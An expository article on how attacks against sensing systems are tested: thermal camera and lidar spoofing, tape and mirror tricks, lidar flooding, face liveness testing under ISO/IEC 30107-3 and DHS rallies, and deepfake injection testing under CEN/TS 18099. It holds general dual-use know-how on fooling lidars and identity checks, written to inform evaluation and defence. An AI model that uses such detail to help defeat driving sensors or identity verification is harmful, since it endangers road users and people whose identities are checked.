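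The team added the measured effect to a public collection of thermal driving images. With the lamp at 150°C, three detectors' pedestrian-detection scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.35, 0.30 and 0.73 to below 0.1. In road tests at up to 40 km/h, the detectors missed pedestrians in up to 100% of cases and reported false obstacles in up to 91%.

To reveal the calibration weakness, a simulator would have to model the camera's memory, not just render scenes better, because the false shape depends on what the camera captured minutes earlier.

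### Tape and mirrors

An attacker can also change the path of the light before it reaches the sensor. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes a "perspective-shift" attack that uses tape over the window of a lidar or camera. Researchers from Munich presented the attack in August 2026. The attacker has to touch the car, but both sensors are accessible from outside. Laskov gives no success rates. CARLA's standard sensors have no window to cover, so testers would first have to measure how the tape changes the light's path before they could simulate the attack.

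*Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cheap attack on lidar using mirrors. A mirror can deflect a laser pulse onto another object, so the lidar reports a surface in the wrong place. In CARLA, a simulated lidar ray stops at the first surface it hits, so the lidar would report the mirror as an ordinary solid object.

### What tests on real lidars overturned

Much of the early research on lidar attacks assumed that an attacker with a laser could add about 200 false points in an exact shape chosen beforehand. The assumption came from work on one lidar, the Velodyne VLP-16. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) tested nine lidars and found that the assumption was too weak in one respect and too strong in another.

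They also tried flooding the lidar with rapid pulses, which scatters the real points to random distances or makes them disappear. The table shows how many points the attacks added or removed on seven of the lidars.

| Lidar | Relevant feature | Points added | Exact shape possible? | Points removed by flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | Yes | 5,358 |
| VLP-32c | Fires two pulses at once | 9,711 | No | 8,778 |
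| Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | No | about 19,200 |
| Helios 5515 | Random timing | 3,203 | No | 4,108 |
| RealSense L515 | Random timing | 321 | No | about 206,000 |
| XT32 | Pulse fingerprint | 113 | No | 113 |
| OS1-32 | Random timing | 28 | No | 28 |

The low numbers for the OS1-32 don't show that it is secure, because the researchers had no laser of the right wavelength.

On the VLP-16, the attack was far stronger than earlier simulations had assumed. With only 200 fake lidar points, an attacker had to find a pattern that exploited a flaw in the detector. A nearby car produces about 2,000 points, so an attacker who can inject more than 6,000 can reproduce a car's whole shape. Defences that look for unusually sparse fakes may then fail.

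On the other six lidars, attackers couldn't draw a chosen shape, so they were weaker than the simulations had assumed. Random timing prevents them from predicting the next pulse, and a fingerprint lets the lidar reject echoes that don't match its own pulses. Manufacturers added both features to stop lidars from interfering with each other. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), a newer attack that adds false points to make a vehicle misjudge its own position, still assumes a predictable lidar. It requires a known scan pattern and may be less effective on newer lidars.

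The Greek framework's strongest lidar attack on SECOND moved points by up to 10 cm in computed directions. The measurements indicate that real equipment is too imprecise to reproduce such small shifts. Even on the VLP-16, it misplaced individual points by about 10 cm, and the whole pattern jumped by about 35 cm between scans. The equipment could easily add 300 points, though, as another of the framework's attacks did.

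### Turning measurements into a sensor model

Testers can measure an attack on real hardware, build the measured effect into a simulator and then try many more conditions than they could stage. Sato and colleagues did this for lidar. In simplified notation, their model places each false point at

x′ = x + (r + e + s) · u

Here x is the position the attacker wants, and u is the direction of the laser beam, the only line along which a false echo can move a point. The random timing of the lidar causes the error r. The equipment adds an error e to each point, typically 10 cm, and a shift s to the whole pattern, typically 35 cm. To represent a fingerprint, the model keeps only a random selection of the points. To represent flooding, it moves each point to a random distance, with a probability measured at that point's angle.

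One earlier simulation had added much larger errors in all directions, which generally made false cars less likely to fool a detector. The researchers used the measured errors to compare five detector designs, with a car at 15 distances from 0 to 14 metres. They also tested five versions of PointPillars, each trained on different data.

The attack's success depended heavily on the training data. On lidars with random timing, false cars fooled the version trained on Waymo data in 16% of cases on average, and the version trained on nuScenes, another public driving dataset, in 100%. The nuScenes version could recognise a car from as few as ten points, which also made it easy to deceive.

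Random timing, one of the two protective features, greatly reduced the success of false cars on most detectors, but flooding could still hide real cars. The other feature, a fingerprint, reduced the success of flooding by 63% but of false cars by only 3% when it let just 100 false points through.

The researchers checked the flooding results by attacking a lidar that faced real vehicles. The detector in Baidu's Apollo system stopped detecting five cars for more than ten seconds. This confirms that the predicted effect occurs, but a test with one detector can't confirm the success rates for the others.

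The model may also overstate the randomness in the lidars' timing. The Horizon's firing intervals varied by up to 0.15 microseconds either side of their midpoint, which corresponds to 22.5 metres by the researchers' formula, c · t / 2. The model uses 45 metres, and its values for the other lidars with random timing are also about twice what the formula gives. Correcting the values could raise or lower the success rates, because they didn't fall steadily as the randomness increased.

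*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, a later study by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, provides a stronger check on the road. The researchers built equipment that tracks a moving car and aims at its lidar from up to 110 metres away. Earlier staged attacks had involved speeds of at most 5 km/h. At 60 km/h, flooding hid an object in at least 96% of cases until the car was 20 metres away, which the researchers take as its braking distance. They could also add at least 1,000 false points at that speed, fewer than in the stationary tests but five times the number that early simulations assumed.

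They then attacked a real car controlled in a closed loop by the open-source driving software Autoware. The car failed to detect a mock parked car and crashed into it. The road tests assumed a straight, flat road and a known lidar height, so they don't show how well the equipment would work on bends or hills.

The same study shows how quickly an attack model built from measurements can become outdated. In the 2023 measurements, flooding removed only 113 points from the lidar with a fingerprint. A new version of the attack, which uses some knowledge of the lidar's scan timing, removed more than 96% of the points in the targeted area, even from lidars with fingerprints. A simulator based on the 2023 measurements would have made those lidars look much safer than they were.

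*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains that lidar data is difficult to repair after a flooding attack because the scan is left close to random noise. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) proposes a chip that stops false echoes inside the sensor by varying its pulses at random. In its threat model, the attacker may know how the defence works but cannot predict the random settings of each pulse.

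## How are face recognition systems tested with staged impostors?

A photograph of the right person may be enough to fool a face check. A remote identity check, such as a bank's when a customer opens an account by phone, usually checks the identity document, compares a selfie with the photo on that document, and tries to establish that a live person is in front of the camera. The last step is presentation attack detection (PAD), which vendors often call liveness detection. Staged impostors mainly test PAD, because a good photograph of the account holder may well match the photo on the document.

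### Active and passive checks

An active check requires the user to do something during the recording, such as blink or turn their head. *Face Presentation Attack Detection*, a 2022 overview, also describes checks that change the colour of the phone's screen, since a live face should reflect the changing light differently from a flat photograph. A passive check analyses a picture or video without requiring the user to do anything.

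The labels "active" and "passive" can also describe how testers run the check. In a US government test covered below, the active systems were those that testers ran with real people from start to finish, while the passive ones received stored pictures. One of the "active" systems asked users for no gestures, according to its maker's press release, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026).

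### How a test under ISO/IEC 30107-3 works

The standards bodies ISO/IEC (2023) publish the international rules for these tests as standard 30107-3. Testers choose several kinds of fake, such as printed photographs, videos on a tablet and silicone masks. They make several copies of each kind, because two masks from the same mould can differ, and present each copy to the camera repeatedly. Genuine users go through the same check. The testers then calculate two error rates:

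APCER for one kind of fake = presentations of that kind accepted as genuine / all presentations of that kind

BPCER = genuine presentations rejected as attacks / all genuine presentations

If 6 of 200 presentations of silicone masks get through, the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) for silicone masks is 3%. If the check turns away 10 of 500 genuine users, the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is 2%.

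A detector typically scores each picture and accepts it if the score reaches a threshold. A higher threshold rejects more fakes but also more genuine users, so neither error rate is informative without the other. For example, a detector that rejected everyone would have an APCER of zero. *Decoupled Representation Learning for Face Presentation Attack Detection under Smart Glass Capture* (2026) trained detectors on pictures from one setting and tested them on pictures from a car. Several accepted no fakes, but only because they also rejected a large share of genuine users.

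An average over all kinds of fake can hide a serious weakness. ISO/IEC give an example with ten kinds of fake and two systems:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| APCER for each of the first nine kinds | 0% | 15% |
| APCER for the tenth kind | 100% | 15% |
| Average APCER | 10% | 15% |
| Highest APCER for any kind | 100% | 15% |

System 1 has the better average, but an attacker who discovers the tenth kind of fake gets in every time. The average also depends on which fakes the testers include. Adding ten more kinds that System 1 always catches would halve its average to 5% without making it safer. System 1 is the better choice only if something else keeps the tenth kind out, such as a guard who would notice a mask.

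Some researchers therefore report only the APCER for the kind of fake that fools the detector most often, as in *Optimizing DINOv2 with Registers for Face Anti-Spoofing* (2025). Many others report the average of APCER and BPCER, which makes detectors easy to rank but doesn't show which error a detector makes more often.

Even a full set of rates covers only the fakes in the test. For fingerprints, ISO/IEC estimate that varying the material, thickness, moisture and other properties could easily produce tens of thousands of kinds of fake. A proper statistical test would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and its results wouldn't carry over to a new material. The standard also covers only attacks at the capture device, so fake video fed in behind the camera needs separate tests.

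### Zero successes in 300 attempts

Suppose testers present one kind of mask 300 times and the check rejects it every time. By the formula used earlier for the printed decal, the upper limit on the mask's true success rate, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

or about 1%. If the mask really worked once in a hundred attempts, 300 failures in a row would still happen about 5% of the time. Establishing the same limit separately for each of ten kinds of fake would take 3,000 presentations.

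As with the decal photographs, the attempts are rarely independent. If the testers made ten masks and presented each one 30 times, the outcomes for the same mask will tend to agree. A common correction replaces the number of attempts n with a smaller effective number:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here m is the number of attempts per mask, and ρ is the correlation between attempts with the same mask. With m = 30 and a modest ρ of 0.2, the 300 attempts provide as much information as about 44 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 6.6%. If each mask always works or always fails, there are only ten independent attempts, and the limit is 26%. Testers can't estimate ρ from a test with no successes, because every outcome is the same. Adding copies of the mask and wearers is therefore more informative than adding repetitions.

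A 1% success rate may also be more dangerous than it sounds because, according to the 2022 overview, someone attacking a remote check can try repeatedly, in private and at little cost. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success passes 50% after 69 attempts. Limiting attempts would help, but PAD tests usually measure only single presentations.

### The Homeland Security tests of 2024 and 2025

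The US Department of Homeland Security has run two public comparisons of commercial PAD systems at the Maryland Test Facility. The first, in 2024, tested six active and 15 passive systems with about 660 volunteers and more than 1,200 attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. The median failure rate for printouts and screen images was 2%, but one system missed 88% of them.

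The strength of the four perfect scores as evidence depends on how many of the 1,200 attacks each system faced, which the total doesn't show. If each system faced all 1,200, a perfect score puts the upper limit on its true APCER at about 0.25%. If the six active systems split the attacks equally, each faced 200, and the limit rises to about 1.5%. The limits for individual kinds of fake would be higher still.

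The active systems had more trouble with genuine users. The department wanted each system to reject fewer than 3% of them, but Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports that the active systems rejected between 3.5% and 58.6%, depending on the system and phone. The active systems made errors with 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 or over. Nine of the 15 passive systems met the 3% limit.

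The second comparison was part of the Remote Identity Validation Rally, held in 2025, with results published in 2026. It tested six active and 12 passive systems with 645 volunteers and three phones: an iPhone 14, a Samsung Galaxy S22 and a Google Pixel 7. Paravision (2026), one of the vendors, describes three classes of attack:

- Class A covers cheap fakes, such as printed photographs and pictures on a screen.
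- Class B covers moderate effort, such as masks and cut-out photographs.
- Class C covers fakes that need special hardware or more money.

Each system had to stay below a limit for both error rates, and the rally also set stricter goals. The limit for rejecting genuine users was 5%, so the number of systems that met it can't be compared directly with the 2024 result.

Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the 12 passive systems met the limit for genuine users, but only one met the limit for fakes. Of the six active systems, two met the limit for genuine users and three met the limit for fakes. The table shows three of the best results.

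| System | Type | Fakes accepted (APCER) | Genuine users rejected (BPCER) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P9, from Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | About 0.5% | 2.3 seconds of processing |
| A5, from Idemia | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds for the whole check |
| A2, from Identy.io | Active | 0% | About 6% | Under 20 seconds for the whole check |

P9 was the only passive system to meet every limit, and A5 the only active one. According to Paravision, the next-best passive system had an APCER eight times P9's, which would be about 14%. A2 was the only one of the 18 systems to accept no fakes, but it narrowly missed the limit for genuine users. Identy.io attributes the miss to iPhones, since the system rejected only 3.4% of users on Android. The rally therefore seems to have judged A2 by its worse platform, which is reasonable because good results on Android don't help iPhone users.

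Identy.io also mentions earlier tests by the laboratory iBeta, with fakes similar to classes A and B, in which its technology rejected no genuine users. The rally found a higher rejection rate for genuine users, possibly because it tested a different version of the product or had a larger and more varied group of users.

The classes describe how much effort an attack takes, which isn't the same as how hard it is to detect. Another vendor, Aware, entered both an active and a passive system. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports that the passive one blocked every class C attack but accepted more fakes overall than the limit allowed. It must therefore have accepted some of the cheaper fakes, which a test using only expensive masks would have missed.

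The published results identify systems only by codes, and vendors decide whether to reveal which one was theirs. Vendors with good results have a reason to identify themselves, so a buyer can learn who made several of the best systems, but not who made the worst.

PAD error rates also don't measure how often an impostor or a genuine user passes the whole check, including the face matcher. The rally tested matching separately, without fakes, by comparing selfies with other people's documents. On the median system, impostors demographically similar to the document's owner produced 11 times as many false matches, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*.

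Each step of an identity check can wrongly reject genuine users, and these errors add up. SAIC's *A 'Real' Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) cites a Homeland Security analysis of 3,024 combinations of presentation attack detection (PAD), face matching and document checks. The median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users, and fewer than 1% of combinations met the targets for both security and ease of use. Three independent steps that each accept 77% of genuine users would together accept about 46%. SAIC, a contractor with its own biometric test laboratory, uses these figures to promote independent testing, which it has an interest in selling.

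### Live checks and stored pictures

The rally tested active systems with people in front of the phone and passive systems with pictures or videos recorded earlier. Stored samples are easy to reuse, and every system receives the same ones, so differences in the results come from the software. The samples have to stay secret because vendors can train on public collections and then score unrealistically well on them.

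Tests on stored samples leave out the capture process. A bank's app might reject a blurred selfie and ask for another, which could help a genuine user but also give an attacker a second chance. An attacker at a live check can also see that a mask has failed and adjust its angle or the lighting. A stored picture doesn't change in response to the system under test, like the recorded traffic in an open-loop driving test. Leaving out these steps could make a passive system look better or worse than it would be in a real product.

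This also weakens Paravision's comparison between the two types of system. The company describes its product as about ten times faster than the best active one, but its 2.3 seconds covers only processing, while the active system's 23 seconds includes everything the user does. The comparison of error rates is also less direct than it looks, because P9 and A5 weren't tested with the same presentations.

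### Dim light and self-service capture

*Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the capture conditions matter. In September 2024, 634 paid volunteers took selfies on the same three phone models as in the rally. The researchers ran the selfies through nine commercial passive systems, which the vendors had set to reject about 1% of genuine users.

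The test had three conditions. In the first two, a member of staff guided the volunteer and checked the picture, either in office light or in very dim light of at most 20 lux. In the third, an app took the picture automatically in a well-lit room, without help from staff. The table shows the share of genuine users each system rejected on its worst phone.

| System | Office light | Dim light | Automatic capture |
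|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| B | 44% | 31% | 24% |
| C | 0% | 66% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 7% | 21% |
| E | 0% | 25% | 2% |
| F | 5% | 50% | 39% |
| G | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| H | 2% | 6% | 8% |
| I | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Systems below 3% | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

Only system G stayed below 3% in every condition. A test in office light alone would have ranked system C equal to G, but C rejected two thirds of iPhone users in dim light. The phone also mattered a great deal, since C rejected only 4% of users with the Samsung in the same light.

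Howard and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between systems and phones. Dim light roughly quadrupled the odds of rejecting a genuine user, and automatic capture roughly doubled them. For a typical system, the rejection rate rises from 1.4% in office light to 5.4% in dim light, or to 2.8% with automatic capture. Automation may not be the only cause of the increase with automatic capture, because the light in that condition was also warmer and came more from the front.

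The study didn't test dim light and automatic capture together, although someone opening a bank account at home in the evening may well encounter both. If the two effects multiplied, the model would predict a rejection rate of about 10%. This is an extrapolation, but it suggests that the separate tests may understate the problem.

The researchers staged no attacks, so the results don't show whether dim light also helps impostors. It could help them indirectly, because a company that turns away many customers may loosen the system's settings, which would let through more fakes in good light as well.

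### Kinds of fake missing from the training data

Attackers can invent fakes that a detector's developers never saw. Researchers simulate this by leaving one kind of fake out of the training data and testing the detector on it. *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Yusuf, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports this test for each of the 14 kinds of fake in SiW-Mv2, a public dataset. They range from prints and replayed videos to masks, novelty glasses and three kinds of make-up, according to *Primitive-Driven Compositional Forensic Visual Prompting for Open-World Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026).

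The table gives the average of APCER and BPCER for some of them. It compares the new detector with CLIP-L14, the next best on average.

| Kind left out of training | Yusuf and colleagues | CLIP-L14 |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph | 0.19% | 9.45% |
| Silicone mask | 0.19% | 0.19% |
| Cosmetic make-up | 3.45% | 6.94% |
| Paper mask | 3.76% | 0.00% |
| Replayed video | 9.22% | 13.00% |
| Novelty glasses | 11.57% | 9.57% |
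| Make-up that hides the wearer's identity | 12.49% | 12.80% |
| Average of all 14 kinds | 3.36% | 3.88% |

The new detector's average of 3.36% is low, but its results for individual kinds of fake range from 0.19% to 12.49%. In the worst run, the APCER may be even higher than 12.49%. In the runs that scored 0.19%, the detector can't have rejected more than 0.38% of genuine users. If it rejected equally few in the worst run, it accepted about a quarter of the fakes.

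Replayed video is a more practical concern for a bank than make-up that hides the wearer's identity, because an impostor wants to look like a particular person. An error rate of 9.22% is high for one of the cheapest attacks. A developer would normally include replayed videos in the training data, but the result shows that training on 13 other kinds of fake isn't a reliable substitute.

A new setting can be as difficult for a detector as a new kind of fake. When Yusuf and colleagues trained the detector on three datasets and tested it on a fourth, the average error was 3.74%. When they trained it on only one dataset, the average error rose to 11.36%. These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used labelled examples from the test dataset to choose which version of the detector to keep, and a company facing a new attack would have no such examples.

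### Computer-generated fakes

Generated pictures could give developers more variety without hundreds of volunteers or masks. They can also protect privacy. SynthASpoof, a project cited in *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026), develops face PAD from synthetic data for this purpose.

An experiment with iris scans shows a limit to this approach. In *A Multi-domain Image Translative Diffusion StyleGAN for Iris Presentation Attack Detection* (2025), researchers trained an image generator on real data, then trained each later generation of it on pictures made by the previous one. When they added these synthetic pictures to the detectors' real training data, pictures from the early generations worked best. The detectors got worse from the fourth generation on, and with the fifth, their detection rates on one test dataset were 4.69% and 3.02% lower than with the first.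 The researchers suspect that errors built up from one generation to the next. The result may not hold for faces, but it is a reason to keep using images of physical fakes.

A generated picture becomes a presentation attack only when someone prints it or shows it on a screen. Until then, it lacks the paper texture, screen glare and camera noise that a detector may rely on. UniAttackData, a dataset used in *DINO-VPT* (2026), contains both staged and digital attacks for each of its 1,800 people. To check how well one type prepares a detector for the other, researchers train it only on the digital attacks and test it on the staged ones, and in a separate test they do the reverse.

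Testers can also compute a pattern and have a person wear it, for example on glasses or a sticker. Such patterns usually target the face matcher, which turns each face into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, and compares the lists. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* gives a common measure of how alike two faces appear to the matcher:

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

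Here u and v are the feature vectors of the two faces, u · v is their dot product, and ‖u‖ and ‖v‖ are their lengths. An impostor wants high similarity to the victim, while someone avoiding recognition wants low similarity to their own stored picture.

In most of these studies, researchers photograph people wearing the printed pattern in a laboratory and send the pictures to an open-source matcher or a commercial face-recognition service. These component-level tests leave out presentation attack detection (PAD). A few studies instead try the patterns on finished products, such as the face unlock on an iPhone 11 or a Samsung Galaxy S10, where the wearer must pass every check the phone makes.

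## How are attacks that bypass the camera tested?

An online identity check relies on the camera of the person being checked. An impostor who can replace the camera's picture with a prepared video doesn't need a mask. The presentation tests described so far don't cover these injection attacks. In November 2024, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) published the first standard for testing them, the technical specification CEN/TS 18099.

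### Where the false picture enters

Carta (2025), in *Injection attack*, marks nine points of attack on a biometric system. Kévin Carta edited CEN/TS 18099 and directs CLR Labs, a laboratory that sells tests of this kind. For a remote face check, the chain with its first two points of attack looks like this:

face or fake → **presentation attack** → camera → **injection attack** → signal processing → matching → decision

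An injection attack replaces the camera's picture before the software extracts facial features. Neither kind of test covers attacks at later stages, such as altering a match score or the stored faces.

Good presentation attack detection can push attackers towards injection. Modern liveness checks easily recognise a screen held up to the camera, as Carta explains, so an attacker with a deepfake has a reason to send it straight into the data stream. The video then keeps its original quality and shows no sign of a screen. A system could reject every mask and printout in a presentation test and still accept a good injected deepfake.

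### The method and the instrument

CEN sells its specification, but the first working draft of the planned international version, ISO/IEC 25456, is public. *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), as the draft is titled, builds on the European text, though some numbers may differ from those in CEN's version. It distinguishes the injection method, which is how the false data enter the system, from the injection instrument, which is the false face or video.

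| | Categories | Possible defences |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A false capture device that the system takes for a real camera; replacement of genuine data on their way from the camera | Detecting false cameras or altered devices; authenticating the device; protecting the data link |
| Instrument | An unaltered recording of the victim; a recording altered in advance or live; an artificial face | Unpredictable instructions to the user or the camera; looking for traces of editing |

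Software that looks for traces of editing can't find any in a genuine recording stolen from an earlier session. Unpredictable instructions can stop such a recording, because the victim is unlikely to have made the right movements in the right order. ISO/IEC suggest more than a hundred possible orders, which five different movements would provide (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120). A live deepfake can follow the instructions, but it usually has more visible flaws than one prepared in advance.

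A test has to vary both the attack method and the instrument, meaning the fake that is sent. If a tester sends 15 fakes by one method and the system blocks that method, all 15 fail for the same reason, and the tester doesn't learn whether the system can recognise a fake. If the tester sends one crude fake by five methods, the system may reject it every time for its poor quality, even though it blocks none of the five methods.

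### What the evaluation covers

CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024) covers faces, voices, irises and fingerprints. It excludes presentation attacks, fakes that the system rejects only for poor quality, and evaluating cryptographic mechanisms such as secure elements (protected chips that store keys).

According to ISO/IEC, an application can't be certain that its data come from the trusted camera, so defences against injection attacks usually depend on cryptography. A laboratory can try to get past these defences, but the evaluation doesn't establish whether the developer built the cryptography correctly.

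Before testing, the laboratory checks the security target, a document that describes the product, the expected threats and the defences. The laboratory chooses the attacks itself and must include some that the document doesn't list. ISO/IEC set three levels:

| Level | Kinds of fake | Injection methods | Working time | Attacks the product must withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | None | Self-assessment, or 2–3 days at a laboratory | Up to 19 points, by declaration only |
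| Substantial | At least 10 | At least 2 | 25 person-days | Up to 39 points |
| High | At least 15 | At least 3 | At least 30 person-days | All practical attacks, including those with 40 points or more |

The working time includes writing the security target, making the fakes and reporting the results. The laboratory doesn't have to try every fake with every method. With ten kinds of fake and two methods, using each kind once would cover only ten of the 20 combinations. At the High level, testing 15 of 45 combinations could be enough.

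### How an attack gets its points

The points measure how hard an attack is. The laboratory scores seven criteria twice, once for discovering the attack and once for repeating it, and adds up the scores. ISO/IEC adapted this method from security tests for smartcards. The table applies their scale to a hypothetical attack, first when it is new and then after easy-to-use tools for it have spread.

| Criterion | New: discover | New: repeat | Later: discover | Later: repeat |
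|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Expertise | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Inside knowledge of the product | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Equipment | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Access to the product | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Access to the victim's biometric data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human supervision | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 23 | 18 | 12 | 13 |

The new attack scores 41 points, which rates it High. A product that it fooled in a Substantial test would still pass, and the report would list the attack as a residual risk. Once the tools have spread, the same attack scores 25, and a product it fooled would fail the test.

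A single point can change the verdict, since a Substantial product fails if a successful attack scores 39 points but not if it scores 40. The scoring also involves judgement, and the total rises by four if the laboratory decides that an attack needs experts from several unrelated fields instead of one.

The top of the scale isn't settled either. In Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a sponsored article, David Yambay of the laboratory iBeta says a High test covers attacks of up to 49 points. The ISO draft has no such cap and leaves out only attacks that the laboratory running the test considers impractical for anyone but a powerful organisation, such as an intelligence agency.

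To fail a product, the laboratory must succeed with an attack and then repeat it once. Unlike a presentation test, the evaluation doesn't estimate the share of fakes accepted (APCER). The approach suits injection because an attacker who has found a way in can reuse it. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that experts at the European Association for Biometrics consider injection far easier to scale up than presentation attacks for this reason.

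### The parallel test on genuine users

A system could stop many injection attacks by refusing every external webcam, but it would also turn away people who have no other camera. The laboratory therefore runs at least 300 genuine transactions and compares the rejection rate with the one the developer stated in the security target. If the test covers the whole system, including the face matcher, the rate also includes genuine users the matcher fails to recognize.

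ISO/IEC recommend that systems reject no more than 15% of genuine users, which is a generous limit. The US government's 2025 comparison of liveness checks set its limit at 5%.

Three hundred transactions also give only a rough estimate. If the system rejects 15 of them, or 5%, the true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 8%. The draft asks for a representative group of volunteers but sets no minimum size, and the range would be wider if a few people made most of the attempts.

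### Laboratory results up to late 2026

Injection testing quickly became a commercial service. iBeta began offering tests at all levels up to High in June 2026, and Mayhew (2026) reports in *Accredited testing lab options grow as IAD providers seek edge* that the number of qualified laboratories is growing.

Accreditation has been slower. In Biometric Update's *BixeLab testing activity highlights expansion of biometric assurance*, the laboratory BixeLab notes that the US accreditation programme NVLAP doesn't cover tests against CEN/TS 18099. BixeLab therefore described its test of Advance.AI's software as "in close alignment" with the specification. It observed no successful bypass "within the scope of executed testing".

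Few results with numbers are public, and nearly all come from the vendors. These are the most detailed:

| Product | Laboratory | Size of the attack test | Successful attacks | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oz Forensics | BixeLab | Web, Android and iOS versions; number of attempts not given | 0% | 0% |
| Aware | BixeLab | 600 attempts with 10 kinds of fake and 4 methods | 0 | 0% |
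| iProov | Ingenium | 40 days; at least 3 methods and 15 fakes planned | 0 | 1.3% |

The Oz Forensics figures come from a company post cited in Biometric Update's *BixeLab test shows Oz Forensics’ biometric IAD protects against deepfake fraud*. ID Tech Wire (2026) reports the Aware figures.

Aware's 600 failed attacks are weaker evidence than 600 independent tests would be, because software tends to respond to the same attack in the same way each time. If the attacks were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true success rate would be about 0.5%. But ten kinds of fake and four methods make at most 40 combinations, and if each combination always works or always fails, the limit rises to about 7%. If the method alone decides the outcome, there are only four independent results and the limit is 53%. These limits apply only to attacks drawn from the same pool as the tested ones,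 and a real attacker would look for attacks outside that pool.

iProov (2026) reports that Ingenium couldn't get any injection method to work against iProov's product, so the laboratory never tried the fake faces and videos that serve as attack instruments. The ISO draft doesn't require a laboratory to make the fakes if no method works in the available time. The result is good evidence that the product blocked those methods, but no evidence that it would recognise a deepfake if someone found another way in. The figure for genuine users comes from iProov's information sheet, *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness*.

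Other vendors have announced passes with fewer details. *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* (Burt, 2026) reports that no attack on Idemia's system succeeded. Biometric Update's *Unissey levels-up biometric injection attack detection certification* reports that Unissey passed at the Substantial level at CLR Labs, which the specification's editor runs. Persona (2026) announced in November that its Android software had passed at the High level, but this doesn't show how its other versions would perform.

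All of these results are passes. Under the ISO draft, the developer decides whether to publish the report, so failures are likely to stay private and nobody outside the laboratories can calculate a pass rate. Government tests could help. *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security is extending its public comparisons to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents.

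### References in identity guidelines

In 2021, France's cybersecurity agency created the first certification scheme for remote identity checks, which already required testers to attempt injection attacks. Carta lists German, Spanish and EU guidance that also covers these attacks, and argues that a shared test plan was needed because each laboratory would otherwise invent its own.

CEN/TS 18099 now affects companies through other rules. From 19 August 2027, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566* (2025) requires qualified trust service providers, which issue legally recognised digital certificates, to check identities according to ETSI TS 119 461, a specification from a European standards body. The regulation doesn't name CEN/TS 18099, but according to Biometric Update's *IAD testing set to take off as QTSP deadline passes*, the ETSI specification refers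 to it and requires a High result for the stricter level of identity checking. Singal (2026), in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*, reports an earlier deadline, the end of 2026, for the providers' biometric tests under the ETSI rules. iProov says the US federal digital identity guidelines, NIST SP 800-63-4, also refer to CEN/TS 18099.

The specification is provisional. CEN made it valid for an initial three years and planned to ask its members after two years whether to turn it into a full European standard. SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026) appears to be the Swedish adoption of the same text, not a new edition.

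The international version is further off. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* was still listed as a working draft in June 2026, a year after the comment period on the first draft closed. iBeta expects publication in 2027, which looks optimistic because the committee and national votes are still to come.

### Can a list of methods stay current?

Experts are discussing a minimum list of injection methods that every laboratory would recognise. This would make results easier to compare, because two laboratories that each report testing "three methods" may currently mean different ones. But a published list would also show developers which methods to prepare for, and it would become outdated as attackers find new ones.

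The drafters' main reply is the points system. Yambay calls it "a little bit future proof" because an attack's score falls as the necessary skill and equipment become easier to get, as with the invented attack that dropped from 41 points to 25. This keeps the scale current for known attacks, but it can't score a method that nobody has found yet, and old certificates don't change when the scores do. The requirement to try methods outside the security target helps with undiscovered methods, but only retesting solves the problem of old certificates. For checks of physical identity documents, the Commission's regulation requires a new test every two years, and injection tools probably change at least as fast.

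The other difficulty is that the subject spans two professions with different methods. A software security tester looks for one way in, while a biometrics tester measures how often a system makes mistakes. Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* reports that ISO set up a joint group from its information security and biometrics committees to combine the two approaches. The draft standard uses a security test for attacks and measures an error rate only for genuine users.

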